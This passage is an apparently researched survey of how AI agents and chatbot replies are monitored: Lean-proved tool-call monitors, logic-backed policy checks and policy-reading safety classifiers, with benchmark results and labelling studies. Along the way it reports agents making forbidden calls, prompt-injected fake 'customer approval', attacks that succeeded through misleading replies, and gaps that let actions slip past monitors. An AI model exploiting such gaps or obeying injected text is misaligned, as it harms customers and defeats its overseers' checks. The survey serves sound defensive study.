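The trigger also leaves a gap, because an agent could cancel the order correctly and then grant the customer a $60 gift card with a different tool that doesn't start the check. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether the $60 is a refund or a gesture of goodwill. The original sentence doesn't settle such cases, so whoever translates it has to decide them or leave them to chance.

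### What a proof can guarantee

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a stricter monitor for the same benchmark. They wrote the monitor, LeanGuard, in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand, ending with 45 rules for 43 tools.

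Before a tool runs, LeanGuard takes the relevant facts from the company's database and from its own record of earlier events. It doesn't accept the agent's word for them. If an attacker hides the sentence "the customer has approved this" in a document that the agent reads, the sentence does not count as approval. The monitor then applies a fixed formula:

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

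The last condition makes the monitor "fail-closed", meaning that it blocks a call when data are missing or malformed. A "fail-open" monitor would let the call through. The policy does not determine which to use. If the shop's database is down, a fail-closed monitor blocks every refund that depends on it, while a fail-open monitor lets wrong refunds through. Choosing between them therefore requires weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed violations, as setting a threshold does, even though a logical monitor has no scores.

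To prove LeanGuard correct, the researchers separately defined what each formula in their rule language means. They then proved that, for every possible record, the program returns "true" exactly when the formula is true of that record. The proof therefore rules out programming mistakes that testing might miss, such as errors in handling SINCE, but it can't establish that the formula is the one the shop wanted.

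The researchers ran five language models on 278 tasks each, first without the monitor and then with it. One version of the monitor only blocked forbidden calls, and the other also showed the agent which rule it had broken.

| | No monitor | Blocking only | Blocking with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
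| Runs in which a language model acting as judge found a breach of the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros are guaranteed by design, because LeanGuard's own rules define which calls count as forbidden. The experiment shows that agents do make such calls if nothing stops them, and that the calls can be blocked without ruining the service. With explanations, the share of tasks completed fell by 1.8 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

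LeanGuard reduced the completion of ordinary tasks much more on a second benchmark, DTap, which includes attackers who try to make the agent do something harmful. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. This was largely because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the agents completed as many as before. The same proof covers both benchmarks, so the difference in results comes from what people chose to permit.

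Lean can also search for an allowed version of a blocked call. Of 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong detail, such as a payment method or an amount, the search found a permitted alternative for 88. In 64 of these, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search may only make changes that preserve what the user wants, so somebody has to define which changes those are. The customer with the lamp might rather keep it than have the money back on her credit card, and a proof that the new refund is allowed doesn't show which she prefers. The researchers ran this search on recorded calls, so no agent has yet worked with it.

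### The facts supplied to the rule

A valid deduction from false or incomplete premises can give the wrong verdict. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes three robots that move between six offices under a rule that forbids any robot to enter an occupied office. The monitor has cameras in only some corridors. Two robots break the rule by way of unwatched corridors, and the monitor detects no violation.

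Criado and Such propose that the monitor reconstruct the moves it missed. One of the two robots started in office *e*, and a camera later records it leaving office *a*. It can make only one move at a time, so it must have gone from *e* to *a* in between, when another robot was still in *a*. That violation follows logically from what the cameras recorded. The second of the two robots never passed a camera, so where it went can't be determined from the footage alone. In their tests, the monitor detected noticeably more violations with reconstruction.

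Ferrando gives a general condition for when a monitor has enough information. Let b(τ) be the correct verdict on a history τ, and obs(τ) the part of the history that reaches the monitor. The monitor can be right in every case only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for any two histories τ and τ′ that could occur. If two histories look the same to the monitor but call for different verdicts, it will be wrong about one of them, however good its logic.

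Ferrando tested this on a simulated agent handling a computer security incident. One monitor, written in temporal logic, allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. It also blocked any report labelled as secret. The other read the reports themselves and blocked any that contained a certain string or were going to an unapproved address. Seven scripted runs contained 34 decisions, of which six were unsafe under these rules. Each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones.

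One action the temporal monitor missed was sending a report that contained a secret but was labeled "not secret". The monitor's conclusion followed correctly from the label, but the label was false. In a further test, Ferrando removed the labels that connect an approval to a particular incident, and the monitor then accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another.

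This experiment shows that two monitors with different information can complement each other. It can't show how often real agents would misbehave, because no language model chose the actions. Ferrando also calls the limits of six and three steps illustrative, so a company would have to decide how long an approval should last. Even then, an engineer could change how long approvals last without editing the rule. The monitor counts only the events that reach it, so if she filters out routine diagnostic messages to save time, an approval that was eight steps old may count as five steps old and become valid again.

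Some of the facts that a formal check relies on are themselves interpretations. LeanGuard requires the customer's consent to certain changes, but its proof covers only whether a matching record of consent exists and whether the agent has already used it. The proof doesn't cover how a conversation becomes such a record, so Lean can't prove whether "fine, I suppose, if it's cheap" amounts to consent. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and in at least one case it recorded a customer's approval but left out the most she was willing to pay.

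### From prose to logic

This problem of interpretation arises at every step when checking documents, because nearly all the facts are in prose. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks non-disclosure agreements, in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret, against a company's own guidelines. It divides the work between a language model and a logic program.

One guideline says that when a company discloses information orally and has to confirm it in writing, the contract should allow no more than ten days for the confirmation. PolicyGuard turns this into a formula and three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the clause covers oral disclosures, whether it requires written confirmation, and whether the deadline is ten days or less. The language model only answers the questions, and a logic program uses the answers to determine whether the contract complies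 with the guideline. If a clause allows 30 days, the model answers yes, yes and no, and the program flags the clause.

The researchers applied 95 guidelines to five contracts and compared the 475 results with decisions that the company's legal team had verified. PolicyGuard's results matched those decisions in 93.4% of cases. The same language model matched them in only 75.8% when it judged the contracts directly from the policy text. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that never flagged anything would have scored 86.5%. (The paper also puts the share of compliant cases at roughly 70%, which is inconsistent with the 86.5%.) The F1 score is a better measure, combining the share of flags that were right with the share of violations that the system found. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, and the best method without a logic program scored 42.9.

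The separation also made the verdicts more consistent. Over ten runs, PolicyGuard gave the same verdict every time in 97% of cases. But a score of 73.7 leaves many errors. Because the logic program applies the formulas mechanically, these errors must come from the choice of passages, the model's answers, the formulas or the lawyers' decisions. The formulas are a likely source because a language model rewrites each guideline to capture its purpose as well as its wording, and people can disagree about that purpose. The researchers test each rule on a contract passage that breaks it, and repair the rule if the system misses the violation. This finds rules that are too lenient, but to find overly strict ones they would also need acceptable passages that look suspicious.

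Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this kind of translation. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes it as using a language model to turn a written policy into variables and rules in a standard format for logic programs. Each rule also has a plain-language version for people to read. A full check of an answer would have to translate the answer into the same variables, which could introduce another mistake. Since the logic itself is exact, any accuracy figure for such a check should cover both translations.

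The two Amazon researchers used the service differently. They had it translate accounting rules and then put these rules into the instructions of an agent that answers financial questions. The agent's answers were correct 94.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a simpler system that only looked up documents. The 94.7% is the accuracy of the whole agent, including its calculator and web search, not of the logic checks alone. The rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points. No logic program tested the finished answers, so the agent could ignore the rules.

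Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested how often language models get formal rules wrong, using the policies that determine who may open which files in Amazon's cloud. They had several models explain 587 policies in words and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The best model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time. Another model built for step-by-step reasoning did so 36.0% of the time, and models without that training between 15.4% and 45.8%. Newer models may do better. But the step-by-step models' explanations of the rebuilt policies were worded almost the same as their explanations of the originals, so reading the explanations may not reveal the mistakes.

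The errors can be as small as a few characters. A model asked to let developers read "project files" might allow everything that begins with "project-" when the company meant only the folder "project-data". Vatsa and colleagues therefore see a dilemma in having language models write policies. If the instructions are complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can translate them, and if they are ambiguous, there is nothing to check the translation against. The second claim seems too pessimistic, because people can often recognise what they wanted when they see the result. A manager who never thought about folder names will still notice that the new rule exposes the salary files, as long as somebody shows her which files it covers.

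The researchers' own tool, PolicySummarizer, helps in roughly this way. It calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, and a language model then shortens the description. The tool compares the short version with the exact one and shows the exact one if they differ by more than a limit the user sets. In a study, 41 graduate students and software engineers compared an old policy with a new one that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. When they read the raw policies, 16 participants (39.0%) correctly answered that the change had removed nobody's access. With the tool, 38 (92.7%) did.

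Everyone read the raw policies first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers estimate that practice alone would have brought the number to about 28. The test was also narrow, with only two invented cases. Still, the 39% is a reason for caution about any procedure in which people review formal rules, since most of these participants saw a change that wasn't there. If a shop's managers sign off on a formula they can't read, their approval doesn't show that the translation is correct.

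### Wrongs that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect translation of a policy into logic covers only what is in the policy. Bhat and colleagues found a gap in the telecom rules of τ²-bench. The rules let an agent add "at most" 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB, so an agent that added 1 GB would follow the written rule and fail the task. With checks based on the policy alone, an agent earned 42.1% of the available score, up from 32.2% without checks. After the researchers studied some of the agent's runs and added rules for the mistakes they found, it earned 71.1%.

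The additional rules came from people who knew what the benchmark rewarded. In a real company, someone would have to look at the runs and decide which had gone wrong, and they couldn't rely on the policy to decide, because the policy itself had failed. Another benchmark had the opposite problem. It warned agents against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". The checks used a cautious reading of this vague rule, and may have blocked harmless actions as a result.

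LeanGuard's results contain similar gaps. The language model judge, which read the full policies, found breaches in 88 runs with blocking and explanations, although LeanGuard had allowed every call in them. Some of these verdicts were mistakes. For example, the judge flagged calls that switched on a customer's roaming service because it had no information showing that the customer's phone was abroad. Others concerned parts of the policy that the researchers had not translated, such as when an agent may transfer a customer to a human colleague. LeanGuard also blocked 164 calls only because two of its translated rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy.

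The largest gap is in what the agent tells people. LeanGuard checks tool calls, and on DTap 289 attacks succeeded despite it. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of these attacks, and in 158 it allowed no call at all. The harm was in the agent's replies, which gave customers the wrong bill amount, made false claims about company policy or distorted a medical diagnosis. A shop could write a rule against misleading customers, but it would need someone or something to decide what is misleading.

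### Can a monitor decide whether an action will cause harm?

A single rule that forbids harmful actions would be simpler than all these rules, but it may be impossible to check in every case. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that monitoring has fundamental limits, and cites a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. According to his summary, they showed that for sufficiently expressive systems, whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime, which means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case, however much time it has.

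The usual proof of such a result starts from Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose an agent wants to run a program that carries out a harmless calculation and then deletes the shop's customer records. The program causes harm if, and only if, the calculation finishes. A monitor that could always tell whether such a program will cause harm could therefore always tell whether a calculation will finish, which Turing showed to be impossible.

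The argument requires a "sufficiently expressive" agent, meaning one that can run any program. No real computer has the unlimited memory that Turing's theorem assumes, but a modern computer still has too many states for a monitor to realistically check them all. A more important limitation is that the result only rules out a monitor that is right in *every* case. A monitor may still recognise most harmful programs, and it can avoid missing any violations by blocking everything it can't prove harmless, but it can't avoid both missed violations and false alarms. Großmann himself says that related results about verifying AI systems describe the worst case and do not make every restricted property hard to verify.

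The refund check avoids the problem because it involves no prediction. It compares two entries in a finite record, so it always finishes. Checks that use ONCE and SINCE also always finish, because the monitor only has to search a list of past events. But the refund check avoids the problem by testing something easier, which is whether the money is going back to the card that paid for the lamp. If a thief used that card and has since taken over the account it belongs to, the refund will pass.

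A clearly written rule can still be undecidable. "Never run a program that will delete customer records" is one example, because it concerns what an arbitrary program will do. LeanGuard blocks any call whose effects it can't determine. On DTap it blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, nearly half of them general commands to the operating system, which can start almost any program. In 2,323 of these cases, the agent was working on an ordinary task and nobody was attacking it. A company that finds this too restrictive can let some of these commands through, but it must then judge how many deleted records the convenience is worth, which formal logic can't settle.

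## Language models that apply a written policy

The online shop's logical monitor could stop a wrong refund but not a reply that misleads a customer about one. Language models can check such replies against rules in ordinary prose. A *policy-reading model* receives a written policy with each item and labels the item under that policy. Its writers don't need to know any logic, and they can change the policy without retraining the model. But a written policy leaves a good deal for the model to interpret.

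### How a policy-reading model works

In October 2025 OpenAI released two models of this kind that anyone can download and run, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests uses such as finding fake reviews on a product site or gaming-forum posts about cheating. The shop could use one to check its chatbot.

Suppose a customer wants to return a $60 lamp, and the shop deducts a $5 fee from every return. The chatbot replies, "No problem, you'll get your money back."

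1. The shop has given the model its policy, which says that the chatbot must not mislead customers about refunds, along with its refund terms.
2. The shop's software sends the model the conversation as the item to check.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the reply.
4. It outputs a label, such as 1 for a violation or 0 for none.
5. The shop's own software blocks the reply, passes it to a member of staff or does nothing.

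If the shop changes the clause, the model will receive the new text with the next reply. A traditional safety classifier instead learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a policy, until it can tell the two groups apart. As OpenAI points out, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so its developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

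Policy-reading models satisfy the condition of external prescription, but their verdicts are harder to call deductive. In a logical check, somebody translates "original payment source" into a formula once, and the same formula applies to every refund. A policy-reading model must interpret "mislead" anew for each reply, and nobody approves its interpretation beforehand.

The model's training also affects how it labels content. The two public models follow an approach OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool on policy labelling tasks, rewarding it when its labels matched the judgements of human experts. This should teach a model to apply policies well, but it could also teach the model which content the experts tend to object to.

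Even at OpenAI, a new policy doesn't always take full effect without retraining. Safety Reasoner is slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, such reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. If a new policy covers something that the classifiers weren't trained to select, Safety Reasoner won't receive it.

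### What the published scores measure

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model's labels under all the policies matched the reference labels. OpenAI also tested the models on a moderation dataset it published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of questions people asked an open-source chatbot. For these it reports F1 scores, which reflect both false alarms and missed violations.

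| Model | All labels correct, internal test | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The percentages for the internal test look low partly because an item counts as correct only if every label is right. If a model labels an item correctly 93% of the time under each of ten policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for about 48% of items (0.93¹⁰). With only five policies, an accuracy of 86% on each would give almost the same result. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it supplied, so readers can't calculate from the 46.3% score how reliable the model would be with a single policy.

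The last two rows show the general models that OpenAI trained further to make the safeguard models. This training raised the smaller model's score on the internal test by 11.5 percentage points. The larger safeguard model, which is about six times the size, scored only 2.7 points higher than the smaller one. The scores do not show whether the training made the models better at following policies in general or at predicting what OpenAI's experts would say.

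A label may also differ from the reference label for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Suppose the shop's reference label for "No problem, you'll get your money back" is 1, and the model outputs 0. There are at least three possible explanations:

- *The model misapplied the policy.* It overlooked the $5 fee in the refund terms.
- *The policy is ambiguous.* It forbids misleading customers, but doesn't say whether leaving out a small fee counts as misleading.
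- *The reference label is disputable.* The person who labelled the reply considered the omission serious, but a colleague with the same policy might not have, and people often disagree about such cases.

In the first case, the shop needs a better model. In the second it should rewrite the clause, and in the third it should reconsider the label. Each case lowers the score by the same amount, so the score alone doesn't show which change is needed. In the ToxicChat test, for example, OpenAI gave the models a short policy adapted from its own, but the benchmark already had its own labels. A model that followed OpenAI's text perfectly would lose points wherever the two standards differed.

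A matching label is ambiguous too. The model might output 1 because it compared the reply with the refund terms, or because it learned in training to flag phrases like "no problem" in sales talk. The shop would find out which reason applied only when it changed its terms.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from the policy. One possible reason is that the examples contain information the policy leaves out. If the shop's staff have tolerated vague promises about delivery but not about money, a classifier can learn that unwritten habit from their labels. It would then match the labels more often without following the written policy any more closely.

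The model's written reasoning can help explain a mismatch, because staff can check whether it mentions the fee. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include made-up content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. *ConsisGuard* (2026) therefore separates whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly from whether the decision follows from the reasoning. The model might describe the fee correctly but still output 0. It might also output 0 because it reasons that a cheerful tone makes the message harmless, which is not in the shop's policy. Someone who checks only whether the reasoning sounds plausible could miss both faults.

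### What the author of a policy has to spell out

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, an organisation for open-source safety tools, recommends dividing a policy into four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and borderline examples. It advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", specify which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggest a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words), though the model can handle much more. The guide also warns that each additional policy in the same prompt makes the labels slightly less accurate.

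Suppose the shop starts with this clause:

> The assistant should generally not mislead customers about refunds.

The word "generally" implies that there are exceptions without saying what they are, so the model has to decide whether the reply about the lamp is one. "Mislead" could cover only false statements, or also true statements that leave something out. Following the guide, the shop might write:

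> *Instructions.* Label the reply 1 if it violates this policy and 0 if it does not. If the conversation lacks the order details you need, answer "review". *Definitions.* A refund statement is any statement about whether, when or how customers will get money back, or how much. The refund terms are printed below. *Violates.* The reply contains a refund statement that contradicts the refund terms, or promises a refund without mentioning a fee that the terms deduct from it. *Does not violate.* The reply contains no refund statement, or only says that a colleague will confirm the details. *Priority.* Label the reply 1 if any refund statement violates the policy, even if another is correct. *Examples.* If the terms deduct a $5 fee from a $60 refund, label "You'll get your money back" 1 and "You'll get $55 back, after the $5 return fee" 0.

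The chatbot's reply about the lamp now clearly violates the policy. The shop has made a value judgement that customers shouldn't have to look for the fee themselves, and anyone who thinks this is too strict can see which words of the policy to change.

Under the rewrite, "You'll get $55 back" still violates the policy because it doesn't mention the fee, even though it tells the customer exactly what she will receive. The shop can fix this by requiring either the fee or the amount that remains. A harder problem to fix is that the rewrite allows a chatbot to bury the fee in the middle of six paragraphs, where hardly any customer would notice it. The original clause arguably forbade that.

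Neither version contains a numerical threshold like the kidney monitor's 20%, but the shop still has to decide what the model should do in unclear cases. Under OpenAI's sample spam policy, the model should lower the severity by one level in such cases. This favours missed violations over false alarms, which may suit a forum that would rather tolerate some advertising than delete honest posts. A bank worried about fraud might prefer false alarms to missed violations.

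The rule also shows how easily an author can leave a gap. The sample defines the levels SP0 (allowed), SP2 (likely spam), SP3 (high-risk spam) and SP4 (malicious spam). An unclear case of likely spam would drop from SP2 to SP1, which the sample doesn't define, so the model has no instruction on whether to allow it.

Such gaps are common enough that OpenAI now offers developers ready-made policies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the company says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and it publishes policies on topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Under one of them, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is acceptable, but asking where to buy it "to try the challenge" is not. A developer who adopts these policies also adopts OpenAI's judgement about where to draw such lines. The company calls them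 a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them, but a small firm without the expertise to write its own policy may also be unable to assess OpenAI's.

### Finding ambiguity before the model settles it

A model given an ambiguous clause will usually still output a single label. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) illustrates the danger with an American judge, Newsom, who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can refer to making land look attractive, maintaining it or changing the environment more broadly. An answer that favours one meaning looks like a finding about English, but it also favours one side in the dispute before the court. Similarly, if the model outputs only a 0 for the chatbot's reply, the shop can't see that its clause also supports a 1. Asking the model to send unclear cases to a person helps only if the model classifies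 them as unclear.

One way to find ambiguity is to reword the policy and see whether the labels change. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used this method to write policies for training their policy-reading model. They wrote a policy, had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning, and had an automated moderation tool label the same texts under both versions. People then examined only the texts whose labels differed, and the team revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

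Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast two policies. One bans "offensive content about protected groups". The other bans calls for violence against members of listed groups and defines violence. A model can apply the first by relying on what people commonly find offensive, but it needs the list and the definition to apply the second, particularly if these are unusual.

The team describes a suitable policy as one that different people would apply in the same way without conferring, but the rewording test compares only one tool's labels under two wordings. If the tool excludes property damage from "violence" under both wordings, its labels will match even though readers might disagree. Having several people apply the policy separately would be a better check on whether it is clear, though more expensive.

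The team also left out policies that require outside information or subjective interpretation, such as judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The shop's original clause would not have qualified. The rewritten clause comes closer because it includes the refund terms, so the model compares two texts instead of judging what is true. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that excluding highly subjective policies may be useful in itself, since it forces people to make their criteria explicit. But some of the rules that matter most to a shop or a forum, such as a ban on cruel jokes, may always be too subjective to qualify.

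*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes another remedy, drawn from American law. It gives a model instructions based on principles like those courts use to interpret unclear statutes. It also revises the rules themselves until models apply them more consistently, and reports initial promise for both methods. The shop could tell its model to interpret the refund policy by its purpose, which would let it flag the fee buried in six paragraphs, whereas a literal interpretation would let that reply pass. Interpreting by purpose relies more on the model's own judgement, so the shop has to decide whether catching such tricks justifies making the labels less predictable.

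### When the policy is unfamiliar

Even a clear policy is useful only if the model follows it. One way to test this is to give the model rules it did not encounter in training. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a test of 543 conversations between users and chatbots, with policies that businesses might write. One of their example rules, "Use no more than three sentences in a response", has nothing to do with safety in the usual sense. They also trained their own model, DynaGuard, on 40,000 other policies and kept the training and test rules separate.

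Meta trained LlamaGuard3 on a fixed list of harms, but users can add their own categories. Hoover and colleagues added one called "Policy Violations" for any breach of the supplied rules, but the model still achieved an F1 score of only 13.1% on this test. The larger version of DynaGuard did better than GPT-4o-mini, a general model from OpenAI, so training on many different policies seems to help with new ones.

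*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested safety models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard produced fewer false alarms on ordinary posts when it received Bluesky's policy than when it used its own categories. The written policy therefore influenced it, but it still adapted poorly. A model trained to accept different policies found most of the violations but also flagged too many harmless posts.

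These tests don't fully distinguish a model that follows the policy from one that relies on other standards. If a rule forbids a bank's chatbot to promise guaranteed profits, a model might flag such a promise because it resembles fraud, without using the rule. Testing for this requires a policy under which the model's usual answer would be wrong.

### When the policy changes or contradicts what the model has learned

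Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule in a policy and deleted only that rule. The conversations no longer violated the policy, so the correct label changed to "safe". In a second test, they only shuffled the order of the rules, which should not affect any label. The table shows results for DynaGuard and for a general model, Qwen3-4B, with and without written reasoning.

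| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with reasoning | DynaGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with the full policy | 26.9% | 55.1% | 56.6% |
| Label changed to "safe" after the broken rule was removed | 64% | 82% | 36% |
| Accuracy with rules in the original order | 75.6% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy with rules shuffled | 72.8% | 77.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard, the only specialised monitor of the three, did worst when the rules changed. Qwen3-4B with reasoning had a similar F1 score on the full policies, but it correctly changed its label more than twice as often after the rule was removed. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's training weakened its ability to reason about policies. They were promoting a competing monitor, and other training differences might explain part of the gap. Still, a good score on unfamiliar rules evidently doesn't guarantee that a monitor will stop flagging something once people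 allow it.

When the researchers removed *all* the rules, the models labelled nearly everything safe, so their labels depended at least partly on the policy. DynaGuard may have needed some list of rules to flag a conversation, but often not the particular rule the conversation broke.

To address this problem, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on several versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, with the same texts labelled under each. A text that violates a strict policy on hate speech might be acceptable under a permissive one, so the model can't succeed by memorising a single label for it. On policies and texts it had not seen in training, CoPE's F1 score for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for LlamaGuard3. For harassment it was only 73%. Because these scores combine results across policies, they don't show how often CoPE changed its label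 for the same text when the policy required it. *SingGuard* (2026) uses similar training, on the grounds that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to it.

The harshest tests come from political science, where researchers use language models to sort texts according to a codebook, a written list of categories and definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposed simple checks for whether a model follows its codebook, such as whether its labels stay the same when the categories are reordered. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) went further in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching the definitions to the wrong names. If the definition of a march appears under "rally", for example, a model that follows the codebook should label every march a rally.

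The models rarely followed the swapped definitions. On news reports about American protests, Mistral-7B followed the supplied definitions in 10.8% of cases and the labels' original meanings in 55.8%. With 49 categories of party policy, it followed the supplied definitions in 3.2% of cases and the original meanings in 30.3%, and its other answers matched neither. Further training on texts with the usual labels made both models the researchers trained more accurate. It also raised the share of cases in which they followed the original meanings despite swapped definitions, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

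The test is artificial because it attaches wrong definitions to familiar words, and people would probably make mistakes on it too. The models were also small. Larger or newer ones may do better, although the much larger Llama-3.3-70B still tended to use the original meanings in a smaller version of the test. But real policies also give familiar words unusual definitions. The shop might define "refund" to exclude store credit, and a model that relies on the everyday meaning could flag a correct reply.

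Examples strongly influenced how the model applied the definitions. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories in reports of political violence in Pakistan and showed the model similar reports as examples. Mistral's F1 score under the new definitions was 0.37 when the examples kept their old labels and 0.74 when the researchers relabelled them to fit the new definitions. If a policy's author changes the criteria but forgets to update the examples, the model may therefore largely keep to the old policy.

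Accuracy can also improve while a model remains sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four models classify news about political conflict. Under their codebook, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it is a concession. Giving the models detailed definitions and examples rather than only category names raised the average F1 score from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels on a sample of 312 texts. The models also did poorly when the researchers swapped the category names, but some instructions still used the old names, so it is unclear how much the models' prior associations contributed.

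OpenAI's published evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't include a test that removes or reverses a rule. The shop could run one itself by taking 100 replies the model flagged under the refund clause, deleting the clause, and running the model again. Any remaining flags must have another basis, such as a different clause or a standard from the model's training. The shop could also reverse the clause, so that mentioning the fee becomes the violation, and check whether the labels reverse too.

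Flags that remain after the deletion might still be useful. If the chatbot insults a customer and the policy doesn't mention insults, the shop would probably want to know. But the model would then be making a value judgement that nobody at the shop had approved, and the same tendency could make it flag blunt but accurate replies. The shop could ask the model to label policy violations separately from replies that seem wrong for some other reason. A manager could then decide whether to add a clause covering the second kind.

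## Human labellers: describing facts and judging violations

Developers test policy-reading models against reference labels, which usually come from people. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people report fewer violations when they know they are applying a rule than when they are only describing facts. For example, people asked whether a dog breaks a building's ban on large dogs may say yes less often than people asked only whether the dog is large. A deductive check treats the two questions as equivalent, because it assumes that a rule is broken whenever its stated conditions hold.

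### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real ones, for clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each code names three features, and any one of them is enough for a violation. With V for a violation, F₁ to F₃ for the features and ∨ for "or", every code has the form

V ⇔ F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ F₃

The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each code. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Some worked on more than one code, but nobody was in two groups for the same code.

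One group, which did not see the code, answered three yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large. The researchers then applied the formula to each person's answers, so a single "yes" counted as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether each item violated it, and then marked which features justified their verdict. Twenty people from each group labelled every item.

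| Code | Features that break it | People marking features | People judging violations | Extra violations when people only marked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | much bare skin; text or images; short shorts or skirt | 439 | 601 | under 8 points |
| Meal | much sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 241 | 262 | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 402 | 573 | 15 to 20 points |
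| Comment | negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | 268 | 258 | under 8 points |

The last column gives the average difference in the percentage of people whose answers amounted to a violation. A gap of 15 points can reverse a majority. Suppose 12 of 20 people in one group mark at least one forbidden feature in a plate of fish fingers with a few peas, but only nine of 20 in another group say that the plate breaks the meal code. A monitor that uses the majority answer would flag the plate based on the first group's answers but not the second's.

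The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Significant differences were usually more common among contested items, on which at least 20% of the people marking features disagreed with the rest. They occurred for 63% of contested meals.

These figures probably overstate how often the problem would arise in a real school canteen. The researchers picked items that arguably had at least one of the features, so their collection contains more borderline cases than a normal week of lunches.

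### Why the verdicts were milder

In the experiment, people who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 features less often than people who only described the items. On average, they were less willing to call a dog large, rather than willing to call it large but allow it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people reject the logic of the rule. The step from the features to the verdict may be sound, but whether people think a feature is present seems to depend on what they think the answer will be used for.

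The researchers tested whether the people who read the code answered differently because they had more information, since a dog that looks medium-sized in a park might seem large in an apartment. They told a third group the purpose of the task, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, but not the rule. This group's answers still differed from the verdicts and, for meals and pets, did not differ significantly from the answers of people who knew nothing about the purpose. The verdicts also did not change significantly when the researchers asked about compliance instead of violation, or when people marked the features first.

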